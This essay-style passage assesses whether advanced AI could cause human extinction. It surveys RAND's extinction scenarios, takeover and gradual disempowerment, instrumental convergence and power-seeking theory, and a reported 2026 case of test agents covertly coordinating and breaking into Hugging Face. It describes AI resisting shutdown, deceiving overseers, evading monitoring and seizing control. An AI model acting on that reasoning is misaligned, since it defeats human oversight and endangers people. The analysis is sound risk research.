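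Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position between the two. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares present systems to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants independent testing and a government power to block unsafe releases. But he thinks the most powerful systems may, perhaps fairly soon, come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials and would then need stricter rules.

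### Danger and profit together

AI's dangerous abilities are largely the ones that customers pay for. By contrast, governments pay for nuclear weapons but consumers don't want them, and no industry stood to lose its main product when biologists asked colleagues not to create mirror bacteria. A company that wants to automate a laboratory needs an AI system that can plan, solve new problems and run in many copies. Amodei expects AI's greatest humanitarian benefits to come from medicine, and he also names biological weapons among its main risks. Armies buy AI too. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth 800 million dollars with four AI companies.

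Profit can also favour safety, since customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions or breaks into other companies' computers. Usefulness also doesn't guarantee that a technology will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI accidents to nuclear power accidents rather than to nuclear weapons. Nuclear power was valuable, but people living near the plants bore the danger, and a public backlash severely restricted the industry in many countries.

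Companies will profit from preventing failures that customers notice and can blame on them. They have less financial incentive to guard against a disaster that has never happened, particularly when precautions would let a competitor get ahead. After the incidents of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had been too confident that AI companies would take even basic precautions.

| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
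|---|---|---|---|
| Plans around resistance | No | No, though they evolve | Yes, in a limited way already |
| Invents new means of harm | No | No | Possibly |
| Multiplies cheaply | No | Yes, in living hosts | Yes, given chips and power |
| First disaster could leave nobody to learn | No; people learned from Hiroshima | Unlikely, except perhaps with mirror bacteria | Disputed |
| Dangerous features are profitable | No | Rarely | Yes |

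AI is the only one of the three technologies that might have all five features. The argument that it has the second and fourth depends on systems that nobody has built.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but still put it in the same class as electricity and the internet, and *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) compares it to the industrial revolution. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that will decide its own future. Their three main arguments are about adoption, power and control.

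Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products. Methods can improve in months, but adoption takes decades because people have to change their habits, organisations and laws. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals would behave, such as whether a suspect would reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Caution about adopting new tools is often justified. One tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

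The AI Futures Project thinks the boldest users, rather than cautious institutions, determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures combine serious uses with trivial ones. An American Medical Association survey found that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

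These figures are now old, and the dispute matters more for jobs and economic growth than for extinction, because an AI could be dangerous without being widely adopted. The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their essay. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a company's own tests, so slow adoption elsewhere offered no protection.

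Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power is stronger. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they think humans have it because of their tools and institutions rather than their brains. In their view, AI is another such tool, so people's power will grow along with it. Much of what limits an AI is also outside its control. It may need permission, money or the results of a slow experiment, which it can't get by redesigning its own software. In some areas, chance leaves little room to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

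The AI Futures Project sees no reason to think AI can't exceed today's best human performance, since people have repeatedly beaten earlier records. It also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that "superintelligence" is incoherent because nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. A parody paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size is hard to define in some cases, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that an AI much cleverer than people could kill them all. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction also has to explain how it would get the necessary power.

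Their third argument is that people can control an AI without first making its aims match their own. Companies can monitor it, audit it, and give it only the access a task requires. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures can work for systems of roughly human ability and can buy time. But ordinary computer security is designed for attackers with limited resources. Intelligence agencies face much more capable enemies, so they protect their secrets and also try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the other side. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence would call for the same approach, with attention to its aims as well as its access.

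Someone can believe that AI is unlike earlier technologies and still oppose slowing it down. The online essay *ai is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, but it concludes that Western countries must not slow the development of their defences while their adversaries press ahead.

### The record of false alarms

People have predicted catastrophe from new technologies many times, and humanity has survived. The first nuclear test in 1945 did not ignite the atmosphere, and particle colliders have not destroyed the Earth. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one wave of AI safety fears a year since an open letter in 2023 called for a pause on giant AI experiments. The latest wave, in September 2026, followed the Hugging Face incident and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic,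 who said publicly that AI might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace the whole debate to the science fiction of the 1990s.

That history starts too late, since Turing and Good had described the danger by 1965, and where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. The record of AI forecasts is better evidence. Forecasters have missed real harms as well as predicting some that mostly didn't happen. The 2025 guide points out that many people expected AI to be manipulating elections by then, and it largely wasn't. It also notes that harm to people's mental health from overly agreeable chatbots took most observers by surprise.

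A run of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. If twenty warnings of extinction each had a one-in-ten chance of being right, there would still be a 12% chance that all twenty were wrong. The record also can't include a warning that came true, because nobody would be left to add it. The Earth's survival of cosmic rays has the same weakness as evidence. Nobody has yet refuted Coxon, whose deadline is still years away.

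The AI Futures Project compares the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing, with COVID-19. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps, one that extrapolated from the virus's rapid growth and one that trusted the general rule that the world rarely changes very quickly. The general rule is usually right, but it failed badly that month. Someone in 1910 or 2020 could have done better by studying the comet or the virus than by counting earlier scares. Physicists likewise dismissed the fears about the atmosphere and the colliders by working out what would happen, but nobody has been able to do the same for superintelligence.

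### What 2026 changed

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor held that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so there was less need to worry about how fast capabilities grew. In September 2026 they conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. Those dangers make the pace of development matter more, because a system that can do harm before its release can do so before any hospital, regulator or customer can reject it. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field, such as hacking, while remaining poor at others.

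They also no longer suggest that controlling AI is easy. They call it an unsolved problem that requires new research, usable tools and changes inside AI companies, and describe themselves as cautiously optimistic. They still think that extra work on control will do more good than extra work on AI's aims, and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Other parts of their case have held up, since the early failures were visible and fairly minor and the public reacted fiercely.

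The largest uncertainty is recursive self-improvement. According to a footnote in the 2025 guide, the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieved it. In July 2026 Narayanan told a conference of AI researchers that the framework was correct "unless and until" some break with the past occurred, perhaps through self-improvement. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were launching an organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They report that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research, but expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also still maintain that human institutions will limit how fast AI can change society. But because their framework makes an exception for self-improvement, it no longer rules out the scenario that worries people most, which usually begins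 with self-improvement.

### Which version of the claim survives

No one has proven that AI is more likely to cause extinction than any earlier technology. The five features are reasons to suspect it, but estimating the probability also requires an account of how an AI could kill everyone and why it would.

Evidence supports the claim that AI would be dangerous through a different mechanism from earlier technologies. Some AI agents already work around restrictions and coordinate with one another, which no bomb or pathogen does. These agents have so far done little damage.

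AI could kill more completely than earlier technologies only if it could keep working without the people who supply its chips and electricity, because it would have to hunt down the last survivors after those people were gone.

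## By what routes could an AI kill everyone?

RAND, the policy institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, has tried to find out directly whether an AI could reach those last survivors. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon start from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed to be wiped out. Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong.

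### Three kinds of attack

The team considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. For nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate, they worked out what an AI would have to do and what would get in its way. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation alone as success.

An AI might start a nuclear war if a government gave it a part in launch decisions. It might also use propaganda or falsified technical data to mislead the people who make those decisions, or break into the control systems itself if safeguards had weakened. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND study at length, reports that the team found "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction by these means. Vermeer expects survivors even if an AI fires all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Even if it aimed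 at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that ended the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Keeping AI away from launch systems therefore matters a great deal for preventing a global catastrophe, but much less for preventing extinction.

Disease worried the team more. AI company leaders also name it when reporters ask them privately what they fear most, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which calls a pathogen that kills on a vast scale plausible but not likely. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a pathogen could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone it infects, so the main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off. An AI would have to find and kill those people by other means, after the pandemic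 had killed the staff of the power stations and data centres it runs on. It would also need human helpers or very capable robots from the start. The team couldn't determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but couldn't rule it out.

Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. RAND's report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". Ordinary climate change would not be enough to kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. The heat from these gases would reach all the survivors, so nobody would have to track them down, and it would not clear after a decade as soot does.

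The obstacle is that an AI would have to direct chemical production on an enormous scale and hide its purpose from the people who worked in the plants, lived near them or monitored the air. The team admitted that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in this. A government could in principle do the same without AI, and people who noticed the warming early might hold it back for a time by spraying reflective particles. The scenario shows that a method of killing everyone is physically possible, but not that an AI could carry it out.

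From the three cases the team drew up a list of what an AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating once nobody is left to maintain it

Vermeer says that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The team concluded that none of the three scenarios would plausibly lead to extinction unless someone deliberately sought it, and that even then the obstacles would be considerable.

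RAND's study did not confirm its starting hypothesis, though it is often cited as reassurance. It dismissed one scenario, left another undecided and found that a third might refute the hypothesis. It considered the methods mainly one at a time, but acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine them, in which case no single method would have to be so thorough. It also acknowledged that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A few thousand people might be enough to rebuild humanity in good conditions but not in bad ones.

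The study is more persuasive about people who misuse AI. A small group might use an AI to design a weapon, but the group would still have to reach everyone who had gone into hiding, and its own members would be exposed to the same collapse of food and power supplies. A global catastrophe is therefore more likely than extinction.

### Taking control first

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that studies such dangers, objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to three methods that people already know about. Its main objection is that RAND assumed an AI would have to kill everyone in order to win, when conquerors rarely kill all the inhabitants of the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam.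 An AI could likewise take power first and then cause extinction by whatever means and at whatever speed it liked.

The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded the Netherlands. Bombing can force a surrender, but someone then has to give orders, guard buildings and arrest people who disobey. An AI would need robots or willing people to do this. The Observatory suggests that it could steal money and hire people, or manipulate the news and social media so skilfully that few tried to resist. Human rulers have always governed through other people, so an AI might not need an army of machines at first. But hired people can change sides, so the AI would have to keep paying, deceiving or frightening them.

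Present AI systems can't kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at: planning over long periods by itself, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could do several of these things to some degree, but they didn't gain lasting control of anything. Axios' list leaves out the ability to survive without people, which RAND's list includes.

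Taking control first would make each of RAND's requirements easier to meet, though it would not remove the need for machines that can look after themselves:

| What an AI would need | In a sudden attack | If it took control first |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of extinction | From the start | Could come later, or not at all if people died as a side effect |
| Control of physical systems | Before the attack | Could grow over years, partly in the open |
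| Deception | Until the attack had succeeded | Until people could no longer resist |
| Operation without people | Almost immediately | Only by the time most people were gone |

The bottom row matters most, because people still make an AI's chips and run its power stations. To do without people, an AI would need robots that could operate mines, refineries, factories and ships, repair one another and build more robots. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took another two decades. Even if that is right, an automated factory would still have to be built after it was designed, although a superintelligence might find ways to shorten the work considerably.

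RAND thought that the pathogen scenario would require widespread, generally capable robots. The Observatory thinks such robots may not be far off, and that hired or deceived people could do much of the work until then. The two disagree less than it seems, because they are describing different stages. Hired people could help an AI take power and even build its factories, which would probably be profitable anyway. But once everyone was dead, the AI would need robots to maintain its power stations.

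An AI might wait to kill everyone until its industry could run without people, which could take years or decades. Until then, people would have some leverage, because they could strike, sabotage the supply of parts or refuse to finish the last factories. This leverage is the best reason to think that a takeover might be reversed. To use it, enough people would have to realise what had happened and be able to act together while an AI controlled how they communicated.

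Once people had lost that leverage, an AI in control would have billions of years to carry out any plan, as a defender of the Observatory's argument points out in a reply to a reader below its article. People in an isolated village could wait out a pandemic but not an AI that ruled permanently. The formula for surviving natural disasters applies here too. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the AI's decisions led to extinction, people would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000.

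But the calculation assumes that the yearly chance never falls. An AI that wanted to keep people alive, or didn't mind doing so, might make them safer than they are now by preventing nuclear wars and stopping pandemics early. People would then have lost control of their future without going extinct. The Observatory's argument that conquest requires few deaths is a good reason to think that loss of control is easier to bring about than extinction, but it isn't by itself evidence that loss of control leads to extinction.

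### Losing the space to live

People have wiped out many species without meaning to, by clearing forests and draining wetlands for farms and towns. An expanding machine industry could similarly displace people by taking the land that grows their food, outbidding them for energy or changing the climate. RAND's finding that extinction would have to be deliberate holds only for the attacks its team studied.

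We can roughly estimate how large such an industry would have to be. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). A solar farm delivers perhaps 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night. Covering all of the Earth's land with solar farms would supply about 1,500 terawatts, or 75 times what people use today, and the world's farmland would be gone well before that point.

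Nuclear reactors need much less land, but nearly all the energy they produce ends up as heat. At about 2,000 terawatts, or 100 times today's use, that heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would. People could survive this, but at 10,000 times today's use, machines would give off more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and nobody could live in the open anywhere.

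How soon this could happen depends on how fast the industry grows. At 2% a year, energy use would take more than 230 years to grow a hundredfold, which would give people plenty of time to notice and object. If machines could build more machines fast enough to double energy use every year, hundredfold growth would take less than seven years and ten-thousandfold growth about thirteen. No industry has sustained such growth, and shortages of metals, sites or cooling might stop it early. Displacement could therefore cause extinction only with the same kind of self-maintaining industry that a takeover requires, and far more of it.

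Displacement also requires that people be unable to stop it. Human industry already takes land and heats the climate, but its owners need food and a tolerable climate too, and governments can restrict it. People would be displaced to the point of extinction only if whoever or whatever controlled the machines didn't need these things and ignored people's need for them. Displacement is therefore something that could happen after people lose control of AI, more than a separate route to extinction.

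Keeping people alive might take only a small share of the machines' resources. By one estimate, feeding everyone takes around 1% of the world's economic output, and that share would shrink if AI made the economy much larger. A superintelligence could also put its factories in space, where sunlight is far more plentiful. But until the economy has grown that much, the land and power that support a person might produce more if AI used them instead. People set aside a few reserves for gorillas, but only because some people care about gorillas. A reserve for humans would also work only if the machines outside it limited the heat they produced, since both would share the same atmosphere.

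Of all the routes, this one most clearly explains why nobody would survive. People who had hidden from a disease or a war would still need somewhere cool enough to grow food. But the explanation applies only late in a long industrial expansion, and it assumes that the machines would make no allowance for people even if doing so took few resources.

### Giving control away

People might also lose control without any AI seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that people have influence over the economy, culture and government partly because these systems depend on them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, each company and government would have a reason to use it, and less reason to look after ordinary people.

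The losses could reinforce one another. A state that no longer depended on its citizens' labour would have less reason to represent them, and AI would give it new ways to influence their beliefs, which would make it harder for them to organise against it. Nobody would have to intend the result. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its makers want would not be enough to prevent this, since the makers would themselves be under pressure to compete. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose business to one that didn't.

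*Position* argues that this process "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes" because disempowerment would be global and permanent, and human flourishing takes substantial resources. That is a better argument for misery than for extinction, since people can survive on much less than they need to flourish. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) diagrams a more definite mechanism, in which AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive.

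Even this doesn't explain why everyone would die. The people who owned the AI companies, or controlled the governments that taxed them, would be very rich, and others grow their own food. Mass poverty of this kind could kill enormous numbers of people and still leave a small group in comfort. Extinction would require the owners to lose control as well, perhaps because AI systems managed their property so completely that they owned it only in name. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* forecasts that this would happen as AIs came to control an ever larger share of real resources, and that people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

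Critics have attacked the earlier steps too. A commenter on an online version of *Gradual disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence for its claims about how societies work. Others expect AI systems to be honest enough to warn people that they are losing influence, and the law to keep property in human hands. They find it more plausible that a few people would gain too much power than that everyone would lose it. Defenders reply that competition could make AI systems less honest, and that an AI needs no legal rights if it manages everything for owners who have stopped paying attention.

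One commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off, would solve the problem. It would help, since people could reverse decisions they regretted, but only if those in control of the AI were willing to do so. A government that expected to lose a war or a trade contest without its AI systems might leave them running even if most of its citizens wanted them off. The harder question is therefore whether companies and governments would serve ordinary people once they no longer needed them.

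The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would be so passive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines the work of Kulveit and colleagues and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements, change laws and sometimes refuse a technology altogether. He uses the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as opening a door that people can decide whether to walk through.

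This objection seriously weakens any scenario in which billions of people lose their livelihoods and do nothing about it. It is weaker against the early stages, when AI is mostly useful and each person who adopts it benefits. By the time most people wanted to resist, strikes might no longer work because nobody needed their labour. Jedlička himself expects the approach of very advanced AI to provoke severe social conflict, perhaps before the technology itself does much harm. Such conflict could stop gradual disempowerment, but it could also be a disaster in itself.

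### Which routes end in extinction

| Route | What it could achieve without further steps | What extinction would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Global catastrophe | Some other way of killing the survivors |
| Engineered disease | Global catastrophe | Reaching isolated groups without human help |
| Deliberate heating | Extinction, if nobody stopped it | Nothing more, but the chemical production is enormous |
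| Takeover | Loss of control, possibly permanent | Industry that runs without people, and a reason to remove them or let them die |
| Gradual disempowerment | Loss of control, possibly permanent | The displacement of even the richest people |
| Displacement | Extinction, if it went far enough | Nothing more, but people must already have lost control |

A sudden attack looks like a poor way to cause extinction. The AI would have to overcome all the difficulties that RAND found at once, while still depending on the people it was killing. An AI that didn't care about its own survival could ignore that dependence, but it would stop acting before everyone was dead. Deliberate heating avoids this problem because the gases would keep warming the planet after the AI had stopped, but of all the routes it most needs a large industry beforehand.

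A slower sequence is more believable. People lose control of AI, either because it takes over or because they hand it more and more of the work. Machines then become able to maintain and extend their own industry. Finally, the AI kills people, either deliberately or by using what they need to live. As far as anyone knows, each stage is physically possible, but none has happened. The middle stage would probably be visible for years, as robots took over mines, power stations and chip factories, but people might welcome it because the machines would be making them richer.

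Premise 2 therefore holds in a limited form. A sufficiently advanced AI could have the means to kill everyone, but only if it also controlled an industry that could run without people, or secretly commanded a very large one that still employed them. If an AI had such an industry and no longer answered to anyone, killing the last survivors would be much easier than it was for RAND's imaginary attacker, and whether people lived would depend mostly on what the AI was trying to do.

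## Why would an AI do something that ends in extinction?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence would want something unrelated to people and would have other uses for the resources that keep them alive. Like most people who fear extinction from AI, they don't expect it to hate anyone. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They therefore want an international treaty to stop anyone from building one.

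The argument that an AI might do something that ends in human extinction combines three ideas: intelligence can serve almost any goal, most goals give an AI reasons to gain power, and training produces goals that nobody chose.

### Intelligence without kindness

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis contradicts many people's expectation that a very clever machine would also be wise and would realise that making endless paperclips is pointless.

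Yudkowsky and Soares defend the orthogonality thesis in *Orthogonality*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family can work out how to make them cheaply, and will keep making them even if they find cubes dull. The same calculations could directly control a machine's actions, and the machine would then make cubes without needing any further reason. It might know enough about ethics to do very well in a written exam, but its actions wouldn't depend on its answers.

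Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood morality would be moved to act on it. Bostrom replies that an AI could be extremely good at planning and still lack that kind of understanding. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who dreads pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be as good at planning as anyone else.

All this shows only that a clever AI with terrible goals is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people worried about AI often treat such an AI as likely just because it is possible. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares all acknowledge that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply anything about how hard it is to build an AI with a particular goal.

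### Why almost any goal makes power useful

An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can't make any after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid that. It would probably make fewer if someone changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent that too. Money, computing power and information would also help it make paperclips. The same reasoning applies to most other goals, and Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A program that can copy itself might have no reason to avoid losing one copy, provided another kept pursuing the same goal.

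The argument applies only to an AI that pursues goals over time. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that a language model isn't very goal-directed by itself. He expects companies to build increasingly goal-directed systems anyway, because these can do people's work.

In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues turned instrumental convergence into a theorem. A simple case gives the idea. Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and nobody knows which state it prefers. If every state is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer shutdown only one time in ten. For the general case, Turner's team defined the power that an agent has in a state s as

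Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can obtain starting from s, with later rewards discounted by γ, a number between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result finite when the agent barely discounts the future.

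The team then took any assignment of rewards to states and considered every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. If one choice leaves open a copy of every option that another does, and perhaps more, it is the better choice under at least as many shuffles as the other. Shutdown leaves no options open, so avoiding it is better under most shuffles. The team also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

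The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that this falls well short of a catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that an agent may not seek power even if power would be useful to it, and that an agent that seeks some power may not seek enough to subjugate humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

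He also doubts that we can learn anything about behaviour by counting shuffled goals. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there, so engineers could make a dangerous AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If this seems absurd, because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do. Similarly, there are more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the road, so most shuffles of a decent person's values would favour harming her. But it isn't just luck that decent people don't harm her, because their upbringing didn't assign their values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI's goals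 at random either.

Tarsney looks for what is true in the idea that agents tend to seek power whatever their goals. He proves that an agent with unknown goals is, in several senses, at least as likely to choose an option that gives it more power as one that gives it less. But many options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that cares about one rare outcome wants the ability to bring it about.

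The theory is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything would serve almost any goal. It is much less predictive in a world of many rivals, where an attempt to seize power would probably fail. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

### Goals that nobody chose

Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it, and more than one set of motives can produce the same score. Thorstad describes a simulated agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but was scored on how few dry ones it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another agent had learned to open chests with keys. When it was moved to a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Yudkowsky and Soares think that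 the preferences training instils most easily are complicated, strange and unintended. They expect a superintelligence to act on them in ways its makers never saw during training.

Thorstad replies that most of these examples come from very simple systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, by now an old language model, and it refused because the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that modern systems understand instructions too well to make such mistakes. But Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect a clever AI to answer an ethical question correctly. They worry about what it would do when breaking the rules would help it.

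The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers better reasons for hope in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote as a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book shortly before joining Anthropic. He notes that language models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness before engineers start to shape their motives. Evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares often use as a comparison, could not have made early humans want to spread their genes, because early humans had no concept of genes. Carlsmith also complains that pessimists treat each case of bad behaviour as evidence that AI is hard to control, but don't treat good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence of the opposite.

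He still finds it plausible that AI systems will have alien motives, and he accepts that letting one reshape the world to suit those motives would be disastrous. He mainly disagrees with the book about how good the motives have to be. Engineers could aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, whatever its reasons for refusing. Image-recognition programs make mistakes that no person would make, but many are reliable enough to use.

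Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that accepts correction is a better target than one with perfect values. They expect attempts to build one to fail, because nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction. Carlsmith is more hopeful, especially about systems that are not yet far beyond human ability and could help with safety research. But he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives to restrain AIs that are smarter than people.

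### Why conflict need not mean extinction

A superintelligence could have goals that conflict with people's without causing their extinction. Companies and governments have conflicting goals too, and they usually compete, bargain or put up with one another. For the conflict to end in extinction, the AI would also need to have no regard for people, nothing to gain from dealing with them, and enough power to kill them all.

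*But why would the AI kill us?* notes that many horses, like the gorillas in their reserves, are alive because some people like having them around. An AI that liked people even slightly might spare humanity too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI would have to care in exactly the right way. An AI that cared a little might edit people to suit its tastes or impose the morals of the 2020s on them forever. Or it might value all living things equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

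Some of these futures are horrible, but several still have people in them. So the reply is a better argument that an AI would ruin humanity's future than that it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the AI to keep even a small reserve for humans. Their expectation depends on the view that the AI's preferences would have almost nothing to do with people, and Carlsmith's point about human writing makes that view less certain.

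An AI might gain more by taking people's resources than by trading with them, so trade may not protect humanity as some people hope. Their hope rests on comparative advantage, the economic theorem that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 chips or 100 tonnes of wheat a day, and a village can produce one chip or 10 tonnes. The AI gives up one chip for each tonne it grows, and the village gives up a tenth of a chip, so both gain if the AI buys wheat for half a chip a tonne. But *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem compares trading with leaving each other alone. If the AI could grow 100 tonnes a day on the village's land, it might do better to take the land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* also argues that a superintelligence could take what it wanted. European colonists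 traded extensively with Native Americans and still took most of their land.

People might also make peace more attractive to an AI. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AI systems to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and creating institutions that let people and AIs make contracts both sides trust. To see why risk aversion would help, suppose an AI can either accept a guaranteed 1% of the world's resources from people or try to seize them all and get nothing if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will gamble whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If it is risk-averse and values resources by the square root of their amount, the 1% is worth a tenth as much to it as everything would be, so it will gamble only if its chance is above 10%.

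Such an offer works only while the AI might lose a rebellion. If it were certain to win and always wanted more, no offer short of everything would be enough. Decisive power is therefore the most important of the extra conditions. An AI that people or rival AIs could still defeat would have a reason to bargain even if it cared nothing for them.

### The break-in of July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were among tens of thousands that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill. Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to leave messages for one another.

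OpenAI allowed two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the group.

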